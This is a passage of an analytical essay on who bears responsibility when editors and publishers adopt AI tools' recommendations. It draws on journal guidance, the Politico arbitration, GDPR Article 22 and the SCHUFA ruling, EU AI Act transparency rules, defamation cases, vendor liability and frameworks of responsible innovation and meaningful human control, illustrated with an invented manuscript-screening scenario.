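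Much of the recent work on disclosure also focuses on authors and research rather than editorial decisions. The JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals, updated its rules in August 2026 to specify when and how authors should disclose AI use and why it prohibits some uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). COPE and the publishers' association STM are among the organisations working towards a global standard for disclosing AI, which STM's *AI disclosure in research* describes as covering how AI contributed to research, not to editorial decisions.

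The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that open-access journals apply to join, may put some pressure on journals. According to slides from the library organisation EIFL, DOAJ recommends that journals disclose their AI tools, validate them and have people check the results. It is also revising its application guide to require clear AI policies. A journal that ignored a discussion document might take more notice if its listing were at stake.

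### Appeals

COPE wants journals to treat an appeal against an AI-based decision like any other appeal. Authors should present sound arguments that the process was flawed, or that the journal treated them unfairly or discriminated against them. One advantage is that a publisher cannot send complaints about its software to a help desk. But an ordinary appeal is about one paper. Authors can show that their study was sound, but they cannot show that the tool marks down authors like them, because they see only their own result.

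How much appeals would achieve depends on who appeals. Suppose the invented journal's editor adopts all 660 flags, and appeals come in for half of the 30 sound papers and a tenth of the 630 unfit ones. That makes 15 + 63 = 78 appeals, which a second editor can read in 26 hours at 20 minutes each. If she recognises 80 percent of the sound papers, she saves 12, or one for every 6.5 papers she reads. If she checked flags at random instead, she would save one for every 27.5 papers.

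Appeals do better here only because authors are more likely to appeal when their papers are sound. If a fifth appealed whether or not their papers were sound, the second editor would read 132 papers and save about five, the same as with random checks. The advantage would also shrink if she saw the original score and deferred to it. If that lowered her detection rate to 40 percent, the 78 appeals would save six papers instead of 12.

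Even in the favourable case, 15 authors with sound papers never appeal. If new authors are less willing to challenge an editor, appeals will mostly help established ones. A publisher therefore cannot treat few appeals as evidence that its tool is accurate.

Appeals can also go unanswered. Megan Fritts asked for a second look at the rejection based on her own dissertation and never got a reply. Under COPE's advice, the publisher would be accountable for that, but COPE "is not a regulator", as Ridgway told The Scholarly Kitchen. One of its subcommittees hears complaints that members have broken the Code. The Code has no provision on AI, so Fritts would have to argue that the journal had violated something more general, such as transparency. For broad provisions such as those on diversity, Ridgway expects the subcommittee to begin with engagement and support, and to act where a member clearly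 disregards its responsibilities. This approach may improve a journal's conduct without getting a rejected paper reconsidered.

Editors would often do better to ask the author before deciding. In 2025, The Scholarly Kitchen published advice for editors who suspect that an author has used AI without disclosing it. They should ask neutrally, avoid rejecting a paper on suspicion alone, and treat the output of AI-text detectors as "hints, not verdicts". The same procedure would suit plagiarism scores, and one email to Fritts would have explained the match. It would be less practical for 660 low merit scores, because almost every author would say the paper is good.

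### Where editors disagree

Editors have not settled how to apply these principles. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among current and former editors of statistics and medical journals at a conference in August 2026. The editors agreed that people must remain accountable and that nobody should share confidential manuscripts with unauthorised systems, but their journals' rules varied widely. The *Annals of Statistics* had no policy specific to generative AI and relied on its general confidentiality rules, while the *Journal of Data Science* had a policy for authors but none for reviewers.

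Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, and Minge Xie, who co-edits the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science*, disagreed over how much detail a disclosure should contain. Hswen wanted authors to report the tool, its version, their prompts and the dates. Xie thought editors needed an account of the process, not a full record of prompts. An audience member had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct them all. A journal would have less difficulty because its screening tool can record each score automatically, so the trouble authors have in keeping records is a weak reason for journals to make vague disclosures.

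Xie also raised the possibility of letting authors choose between human-only and AI-assisted review, though no journal on the panel had introduced this. Author consent would help with confidentiality, and a secure system run by the publisher might too. But Yan and colleagues point out that neither would show that the AI's evaluation is reliable. Authors who agree to AI-assisted review have not agreed to let an editor reject their paper without reading it. They might also feel they had little choice but to agree if human-only review took months longer.

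Enforcement was another problem. Hswen said that *JAMA* keeps a record of reviewers suspected of using AI, but that violations are hard to prove and editors are reluctant to lose qualified reviewers. Xie doubted that journals could police authors' use of AI and preferred to judge papers on their merits. A publisher checking on its own editors faces neither difficulty, since it can find out whether they opened a manuscript before rejecting it.

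Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, said he had become more selective at the screening stage and acknowledged that this risks rejecting strong work without a specialist's evaluation. Hswen worried that overwhelmed editors would fall back on authors they already know. The rejected author might therefore have done no better at a journal without a screening tool, which makes it harder to blame the tool for his rejection. This does not help the publisher, however, if the publisher promised him more than such a journal would have given him.

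### A newsroom rule that an arbitrator enforced

Newsrooms also write their own rules. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines*, published in July 2026, Emily Goligoski interviewed people from news organisations including Reuters, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and The Wall Street Journal. All of them said newsrooms need training and some form of oversight as well as a written policy. A dispute at Politico shows what can happen when staff have the power to enforce a rule.

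The first union contract for Politico's journalists, ratified in 2024, required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight. The union complained that two products broke these terms, and an arbitrator agreed in November 2025. Ponsford (2025) reported the ruling in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette that drew on the union's account.

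According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), one of Politico's two AI tools posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the home page. Nobody edited the summaries first, and Politico did not correct their factual errors. The other tool, a report builder, generated 500-word reports for subscribers that cited journalists' bylined work, also without editorial review. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back the summaries.

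Both products published text automatically, with no editor reviewing it or adopting a recommendation, so the case did not test how carefully a person must review AI output. If an editor had glanced at each summary, the union would have had a weaker argument about oversight, though its complaint about notice would have been just as strong.

The contract made the company responsible for providing oversight, and the arbitrator found that it had failed to do so. No individual editor took the blame. The journalists could also get a remedy because they had a union, a contract and an arbitrator. The rejected author has none of these, and the editor has them only if her own contract includes similar terms. With 60 days' notice of the screening tool, she could have asked for its error rate before she had to use it.

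### What the editor must check, and whether she can

Some duties to check AI output are easy to perform. Yan and colleagues disclose that OpenAI's Codex helped draft their account of the panel, and they accept responsibility for the result. They checked the attributed remarks against a transcript. An editor can likewise check an AI tool's specific criticism against the paper.

Other duties require information that the editor does not have. The *AI Policy* of the academic publisher John Benjamins (last updated in November 2026) makes users of generative AI responsible for understanding a tool's "properties and limitations and its fitness for the purpose". At the invented journal, that would include the tool's error rates, which she can't work out from the scores on her screen.

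COPE gives publishers a complementary duty to make sure that suppliers are transparent about how they built and trained their tools, report any known biases, and explain how the tools arrive at their recommendations. COPE also suggests a testing phase so that editors will trust the results. It would be better to aim for trust that matches the tool's accuracy. A test that gave the editor the tool's error rates for her own journal would serve that purpose and let her perform the duty John Benjamins describes.

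Elsevier says it rigorously evaluates its tools for bias, and an editor can reasonably rely on that evaluation. If the evaluation missed something, however, it is hard to see how she can be "fully" responsible, unless this means only that she has to answer to the author for the decision.

Even with perfect information, she might not have time to evaluate every paper. At 20 minutes each, she can independently evaluate only 159 of the 660 flagged papers in her 53 hours. If the publisher insists that she clear the queue in that time and evaluate every paper independently, she cannot do both. If she meets the deadline by skipping independent evaluations and rejects a sound paper, the publisher can say that she broke its policy. A rule about human responsibility can therefore turn an editor into the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

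The editor also cannot do everything that responsibility for a mistake may require. She can explain the decision, apologise and send the paper out for review, but she usually cannot replace the tool, renegotiate the vendor's contract or search the publisher's other journals for the same error. COPE's rule has the advantage of naming the publisher, which can take these steps.

A written rule that the editor remains responsible is still useful. It stops her from giving "the tool recommended it" as a complete answer, and the author knows whom to write to. If her publisher's policy requires her to evaluate every paper independently, she could also cite that requirement when she asks for the other 167 hours.

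## What the law attaches to a recommendation that a human adopts

Courts and regulators do not have to accept a publisher's policy statement that the editor makes every decision. Under EU data protection law, a score can count as the decision even if someone at another company later acted on it. Media and defamation law attach duties to whoever controls what gets published, whether or not software suggested it. Legislators and judges developed most of these rules for loans, broadcasts and faulty goods, and the rules are poorly suited to a rejected manuscript.

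### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, restricts some automated decisions about people. It applies when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

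An organisation might hope to avoid all this by having a human issue the decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

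The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The hypothetical editor is in much the same position as the lender when she tells the author that the tool gave his paper a low score.

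According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the hard question in the case was whether a score could be a decision, and the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the score. The result therefore depends on the facts about a particular organisation, which can be hard to interpret. If the editor adopts all 660 rejection flags, she draws strongly on the tool by any measure. If she instead checks every flag carefully and saves 24 of the 30 sound papers, she still rejects 636 of the 660, or 96 percent, which is also "almost all cases". Because most of the flags are right, careful and careless editors will both agree with the tool nearly all the time, so a court would have to look at how the editor reached her decisions.

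Regulators do not count it as human involvement when a person routinely applies automated results without any real influence on the outcome. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The hypothetical editor has the authority to refuse a flag and the competence to judge a paper. But with 53 hours for 660 papers, she lacks the capacity to judge most of them, so her publisher could still fail this test.

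The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report on common but flawed assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It later published a checklist, which DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends to companies as well. Neither document binds a publisher, but a publisher that ignored both would find it harder to argue that its oversight was serious.

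Unlike most vendors, SCHUFA produced scores as a business of its own. A vendor that scores manuscripts only on a publisher's instructions would probably be what the GDPR calls a processor. The publisher would then be the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. It would both produce the score and act on it, so the author could take his questions to the publisher.

If Article 22 applied, he could ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that this requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. A publisher that had bought a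 tool without learning how it worked would struggle to comply.

### Whether a desk rejection is serious enough

A manuscript score linked to a named author is probably personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU decided that an exam candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data, and a manuscript with a tool's comment on it is fairly similar.

It is much less clear that a desk rejection has a big enough effect. It seldom changes anyone's legal rights, because journals generally have no duty to publish a paper. The author would have to show that it affected them as significantly as a change in their legal rights would. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions with such an effect. Regulators add decisions about university admission and access to health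 services. They consider whether the decision significantly affects a person's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them.

One ordinary desk rejection probably doesn't meet these standards, because the author loses some months and submits elsewhere. But a decision that has little effect on most people can have a significant effect on some, and a researcher whose contract is about to end might lose his job because he lacks one more publication. The effect would also be greater if many journals used the same tool and it marked him down at each. An automated finding of plagiarism would be more likely to meet the standards than a low score for the paper's significance, especially if the publisher reported the finding to his university.

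Even a serious effect might not be enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression. They must allow exemptions where necessary, which can cover Article 22 and differ in scope between countries. A newspaper choosing its front page has a strong claim to an exemption, since a right to contest the choice would let the subjects of stories interfere with editing. A journal can make a similar argument about choosing papers, but its freedom of expression less clearly requires it to reject papers that nobody has read, or to keep the reasons secret from their authors.

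Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April 2026 kept the prohibition and clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

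### Editorial responsibility and the duty to label

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive defines editorial responsibility as effective control over which programmes a service selects and how it organises them, in a broadcast schedule or an on-demand catalogue. The European Media Freedom Act uses a similar definition that includes press publications. Under both laws, someone can have editorial responsibility without being legally liable for the content.

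A broadcaster can meet this definition without choosing every item by hand. If its editors set the rules for a recommendation system and can change the results, they have effective control. Effective control would be harder to show if a supplier provided the ranking and nobody at the broadcaster could override it.

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers text published on or after that date, even if an outlet generated it earlier.

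Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a review counts only if one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. Spell-checking does not qualify, nor does having an editorial policy or giving "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

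An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold editorial responsibility. Whoever holds it must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find their contact details easily. The organisation that uses the AI system has the duty to label, and the European Commission does not treat a journalist working under that organisation's instructions as a separate user. The organisation, not the journalist, therefore faces the fine. It can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

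The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. To prove that they comply, news organisations can rely on their existing review procedures, including under a voluntary code of practice that commits its signatories to human review, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

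In 2024, Politico posted AI-written live summaries without editing them. They would have needed a label if Politico had published them in the EU after the rule took effect, though a proper check by an editor could have removed that requirement. When review replaces the label, readers get a named party to complain to instead of a warning that AI wrote the text. That is reasonable if the review took place, but readers cannot tell from the page whether it did.

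Article 50(4) covers text, not the choice of what to publish. If the invented journal published an AI-written summary of a paper on public health, its editor would have to check the facts or the publisher would have to label the summary. The tool's comment on the rejected paper would need neither a check nor a label, even if the editor pasted it into her letter, because the guidelines do not count private correspondence as published. The Act therefore gives her publisher more reason to have her review a short summary than advice to reject a whole paper.

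Article 50(2) may eventually help authors a little. It requires companies that supply generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that suppliers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An author might be able to detect such a mark in a comment from a screening tool, if the mark survived being copied into an email.

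### A rule about automation bias that does not cover editors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions.

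That describes a manuscript-screening tool well, but Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Apart from AI built into regulated products, these are systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, in fields such as biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services. Choosing papers or news stories is not on the list. The same software could still become high-risk if a newspaper used story scores to evaluate its reporters' performance, which falls under employment, or if a university used a manuscript tool to mark dissertations, which falls under education.

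Even for listed uses, the obligation does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed it for these uses until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July.

A publisher could voluntarily adopt Article 14's standard, but making editors aware of automation bias would not be enough, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after being trained about it. Article 14 also requires that people be able to disregard the tool's output. This would help the hypothetical editor more if her publisher took it to include time to form her own view.

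### Defamatory material that a tool selected

A publisher faces more legal risk from publishing material that a tool recommends than from wrongly rejecting material on a tool's advice. In October 2023, Microsoft's news site MSN carried the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" with a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning. The accused was someone else, whom a court later acquitted. An outlet called BNN Breaking had produced the story by using an AI chatbot to paraphrase another site's article, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet*. The story was on the default home page of everyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser for hours.

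Fanning began a defamation claim, and in January 2024 his lawyers asked Ireland's High Court for permission to serve papers on BNN in Hong Kong, according to *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (The Irish Times, 2024). RTÉ, the broadcaster he worked for, reported that he also wanted to sue two Microsoft companies. The court heard that the article wrongly suggested he was a criminal and a danger to minors, and that it had been taken down the day after it appeared. No court had yet ruled on those allegations.

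Microsoft's position may depend on how the article reached the home page. Ireland's Defamation Act 2009 gives a defence to someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. EU law also protects companies that merely host other people's material and do not know it is unlawful. In a 2021 copyright case involving YouTube, the CJEU held that automatically recommending videos does not by itself give a platform specific knowledge of unlawful content. If software picked the BNN article, Microsoft could try these arguments. If an editor had read and chosen the article, she would have acted as an editor, and her employer could hardly claim not to have known what it said.

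A company can therefore become easier to sue when a person adopts the software's recommendation, which gives it a perverse reason to leave selection to the software. The incentive is weaker for a company that pays for articles and features them as part of its own news service, because a court may treat it as a publisher anyway. A newspaper cannot use these defences for its own pages. In Irish and English law, the person suing generally does not have to prove that a newspaper was careless, so "the tool suggested it" is not a defence. An editor's checks matter mainly if the newspaper argues that it published responsibly on a matter of public interest.

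American defamation law requires plaintiffs to prove fault. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to investigate does not prove such doubts. An editor who adopts a tool's text after barely reading it may therefore be safer from a politician's claim than one who reads it, notices a contradiction and publishes anyway. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence, so failing to read the text would count against the editor.

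In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It produced a false summary in which the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had access to the real complaint, realised that the summary was wrong and did not publish it. A Georgia court decided the case in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong. It also found that Walters had not proved fault or recoverable damages. If Riehl had published the summary, he would have found it much harder to defend himself, because he had access to the complaint that contradicted it and had seen the warnings.

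Other cases give little guidance on adopted recommendations. As of November 2025, no UK court had ruled on a defamation claim about AI-generated content, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Many American claims concern output that users see directly, with no editor in between. For example, Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million after Bing conflated him with a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

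Defamation law seldom helps a rejected author. A letter that accuses only its recipient of plagiarism is not defamatory in English law, because nobody else has read it. Repeating the accusation to the author's university can be defamatory, but the law protects an editor who reports honestly to someone with a legitimate interest in the report. She would probably keep that protection if she carelessly but sincerely believed a plagiarism score. She could lose it if she did not care whether the accusation was true.

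### Claims against the vendor

A publisher that suffers a loss because of a bad tool can sue the vendor under their contract, but software licences commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy, make the customer responsible for decisions and cap the damages. Courts in some countries can strike down such terms if they are unreasonable, but the publisher still has to prove that the vendor broke a promise. If the vendor of the invented tool promised only that 95 percent of its rejection flags would be right, the vendor kept that promise even though the tool flagged 30 sound papers.

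The author is not a party to that contract. He would probably have to sue the vendor for negligence, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses between parties who have had no dealings with each other. English law makes exceptions for some careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable credit reference for a client. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care in such a case, but this bank was protected because it had given the reference "without responsibility". In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the Lords held that a company that gave another firm a damaging reference about a former worker could owe him a duty of care.

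A low score resembles a damaging reference, since a third party relies on it to turn somebody down. But the company in *Spring* knew the man it was writing about, while the vendor has never dealt with the author. The author would also have to prove that the journal would otherwise have published his paper and that the rejection cost him money. The vendor would reply that its tool only gave advice and the editor made the decision. That reply would be less convincing if the vendor had advertised the tool as a way to avoid reading the papers.

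An author might also claim compensation under the GDPR for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. If the vendor only processed data for the publisher, it would be liable only for breaking its own duties under the regulation or departing from the publisher's instructions. The author would usually have a better claim against the publisher, but only if the rejection fell under Article 22 or broke another of the regulation's rules.

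The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first because it treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and it cannot reduce that liability because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The editor's decision to adopt the recommendation would therefore not by itself protect the vendor.

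But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Its preamble adds that purely economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The author lost several months, a publication and perhaps a job, none of which the directive covers. He could claim only if the rejection had made him ill, and he would then need medical evidence and proof that a defect in the tool had caused the illness.

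## How responsible innovation would settle responsibility before a tool is used

The law gives the rejected author few ways to make anyone answer for a mistake after it happens. A publisher could do more for the author by deciding, before it starts using the tool, who must prevent, find and correct such mistakes. Responsible innovation is an approach that assigns these duties while people are still developing a technology or deciding whether to adopt it.

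The philosopher Ibo van de Poel defined two directions of responsibility in 2011. An editor has forward-looking responsibility to authors for something if she owes it to them to see that it happens. She has backward-looking responsibility if it is fitting for them to hold her responsible for it afterwards. Blame often depends on an earlier duty. Suppose the invented publisher assumed that the vendor had counted how many sound papers its tool flags, and the vendor assumed that the publisher would do it. Each then has some excuse. A contract that gave the job to the vendor would remove the vendor's excuse and make it more likely that somebody did the counting.

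David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is new and its effects are unknown, but expensive to change once they are clear. A publisher can most easily get changes from a vendor before it signs the contract. Two years later it knows far more about the tool, but it may have cut its editors' hours on the assumption that they will use it.

### Four dimensions and twelve duties

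*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes four dimensions of the approach. Anticipation means asking "what if" questions about a technology, including questions about unintended effects. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and accepting that other people may see the problem differently. Inclusion means involving the people the technology affects as well as experts. Responsiveness means being able to change course when circumstances change or the public objects.

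They describe how the approach worked in SPICE, a British geoengineering project that planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. The funder made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel. The panel asked for more work, including on public engagement, and the funder postponed the test. The researchers later cancelled it, partly because a patent application had created a possible conflict of interest. Spraying a little water is not dangerous, so an ordinary safety review would probably have let the test go ahead.

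A journal can also set a point at which it may still reject a tool. The table lists one duty for each party under each dimension.

| | Publisher | Editor | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Test the tool on the journal's own papers before using it | Work out whether she can check its flags in the hours she has | Report how many sound papers it flags, as well as how many flags are right |
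| Reflexivity | Ask whether the aim is better decisions or only faster ones | Write down what she thinks merits review and compare it with what the tool rewards | State what the score predicts and whose past decisions it learned from |
| Inclusion | Consult authors, reviewers and editors while it can still refuse the tool | Pass on authors' complaints and her own doubts | Let customers and outside researchers test the tool |
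| Responsiveness | Suspend the tool if losses pass an agreed limit, and reopen the affected papers | Override wrong flags and report them | Give notice of model changes and correct known faults |

The publisher's test has to be large enough to find sound papers that the tool wrongly flags. Suppose the invented journal runs the tool for a trial year without showing editors the scores, and sends a random sample of the 660 flagged papers to reviewers. A sample of 20 has about a 39 percent chance of containing none of the 30 sound papers, so the tool could easily appear to make no mistakes. A sample of 66 would contain three on average, and has only about a 4 percent chance of containing none. Sixty-six extra reviews are a lot of work, but without them the journal would have no idea how many sound papers it would lose by using the tool.

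Reflexivity affects what the publisher measures. If the publisher thinks the problem is that editors take too long to reject hopeless papers, it will judge the tool by the time it saves. An author might think the problem is that nobody reads his paper properly, in which case the same tool would make the problem worse.

### What innovators can be responsible for

*Varieties of responsibility* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2018) discusses two problems with giving innovators extra duties. Many people contribute to an innovation, and its effects are hard to predict, so it is unclear who should have which duty. Duties to anticipate problems may also conflict with blame for what has already gone wrong. For example, a vendor that expects blame for every sound paper its tool flags has a reason not to look for these mistakes.

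They respond by separating the things an innovator can be responsible for, which include outcomes and process. The 30 lost papers are an outcome, while whether the vendor ran proper tests is a matter of process, over which the vendor has much more control. They also separate blame and liability from "accountability", which they use to mean having to explain one's conduct, so it is closer to answerability. A publisher could require its vendor to explain every error it finds but reserve penalties for skipped tests or concealed results, so that the vendor has less to fear from counting errors.

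Van de Poel and Sand also distinguish holding people responsible from people taking responsibility, which may go beyond what others can demand of them. They consider the willingness to take responsibility crucial to responsible innovation. It is desirable in a vendor, but a publisher should not depend on it. The contract should require the vendor to report error rates, since doing so takes little effort and authors have a great deal to lose without it.

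### Asking authors too late

Angry Robot, a British publisher of science fiction and fantasy, learned what authors thought of its plans only after announcing them. On 8 April 2024, it said it would take submissions directly from authors between 22 and 28 April. Angry Robot's *Open Submissions 2024* (2024) explains that the publisher had skipped the previous year because its team was overstretched and other publishers were receiving large numbers of AI-generated submissions. This time it would use Storywise, a portal that grades submissions to help sort them.

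The publisher had anticipated one objection by giving an assurance that Storywise was not generative AI and did not learn from authors' work (Cader, 2024, *Open Submissions, Closed to AI*). But authors objected strongly to any use of AI in evaluating their writing, and by the next day Angry Robot had dropped the idea. The newsletter Astrolabe quotes Angry Robot's publisher, Eleanor Teasdale, as saying that creative and editorial work "should be done by humans for humans". Some confusion remained, as two authors reported under the replacement post that their emails to a Storywise address had bounced. Angry Robot (2024) directed them to instructions it had updated on 15 April.

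Angry Robot was responsive, and it kept the original post online for transparency. But it announced the plan only two weeks before the opening date, so it could do little except go ahead or cancel. If it had asked authors months earlier, they might have accepted software that checked only a manuscript's length and genre, or a promise that an editor would read every manuscript with a low grade. They might also have refused both. The episode does not show whether Storywise grades manuscripts well. The protest also did not keep the software out of the wider company, since Watkins Media, which owns Angry Robot, was using Storywise for submissions by 2025.

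Angry Robot's authors could protest only because the publisher had been open about its plans. The researcher whose journal paper was rejected could not have objected, because he did not know about the tool. A publisher that responded to a protest by disclosing less next time would avoid another protest, but it would also deprive authors of their only chance to influence the decision.

### Testing for meaningful human control

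After consultation, a publisher still has to decide how to arrange the work so that people stay in control of it. Meaningful human control is a design standard meant to guide that decision. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people thought that having a human push a button whenever a light comes on was not enough.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to whole systems of people, software and institutions, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

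- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

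Tracking requires more than a good record, because it also depends on what the tool would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the tool flags an unfit paper, for example, the publisher needs to know whether it would still have flagged the paper had it been sound. The invented tool's error rates do not show what it responds to. The publisher could find out more by rewriting a sound paper in clumsier English, without changing the science, and seeing whether the score falls. It could also put a fatal error into a well-written paper and see whether the score stays the same. Biswas and colleagues did something similar when they planted flaws in published papers.

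Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the people in the system can supply the responsiveness that the software lacks, so the software does not have to pass this test by itself. If the editor had opened the flagged paper and recognised that it was sound, the system as a whole would have tracked that fact. She did not open it, so nothing in the system responded to the paper's merits. The publisher could also change the conditions in which the tool works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a journal could send interview-based studies straight to an editor if tests showed that the tool handled them badly.

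Tracing is also a problem in the invented case. The vendor's engineers may know how often the tool is wrong, but they consider rejection the editor's responsibility. The editor knows that authors will hold her responsible, but she has never seen the error rates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and say this arguably leaves a responsibility gap.

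The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet than it first appears. A manager at the publisher could have ordered a test and foreseen complaints, so the system may meet it. But that would help the author very little, since nobody used the available knowledge. The publisher should therefore take the easy step of naming one manager who has to see the error rates, approve the threshold and answer authors' complaints about the tool.

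Before they start using a system, users have their own duty to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Van den Hoven calls this meta-task responsibility. A pilot, for example, should find out before take-off whether he can override the collision-avoidance system. The editor could have worked out how little time she would have for each flagged paper, and objected before the first submission arrived. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult, as a vendor does when it keeps its tool's error rates secret.

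Looking for everyone whose plans shaped the outcome also counteracts the habit of blaming the nearest person. In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the state authorities share the moral responsibility, because Uber chose to test unsafe technology on public roads and Arizona allowed it to attract technology companies. At the journal, the same search would lead to whoever decided that 53 hours were enough.

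### Whose reasons a tool should follow

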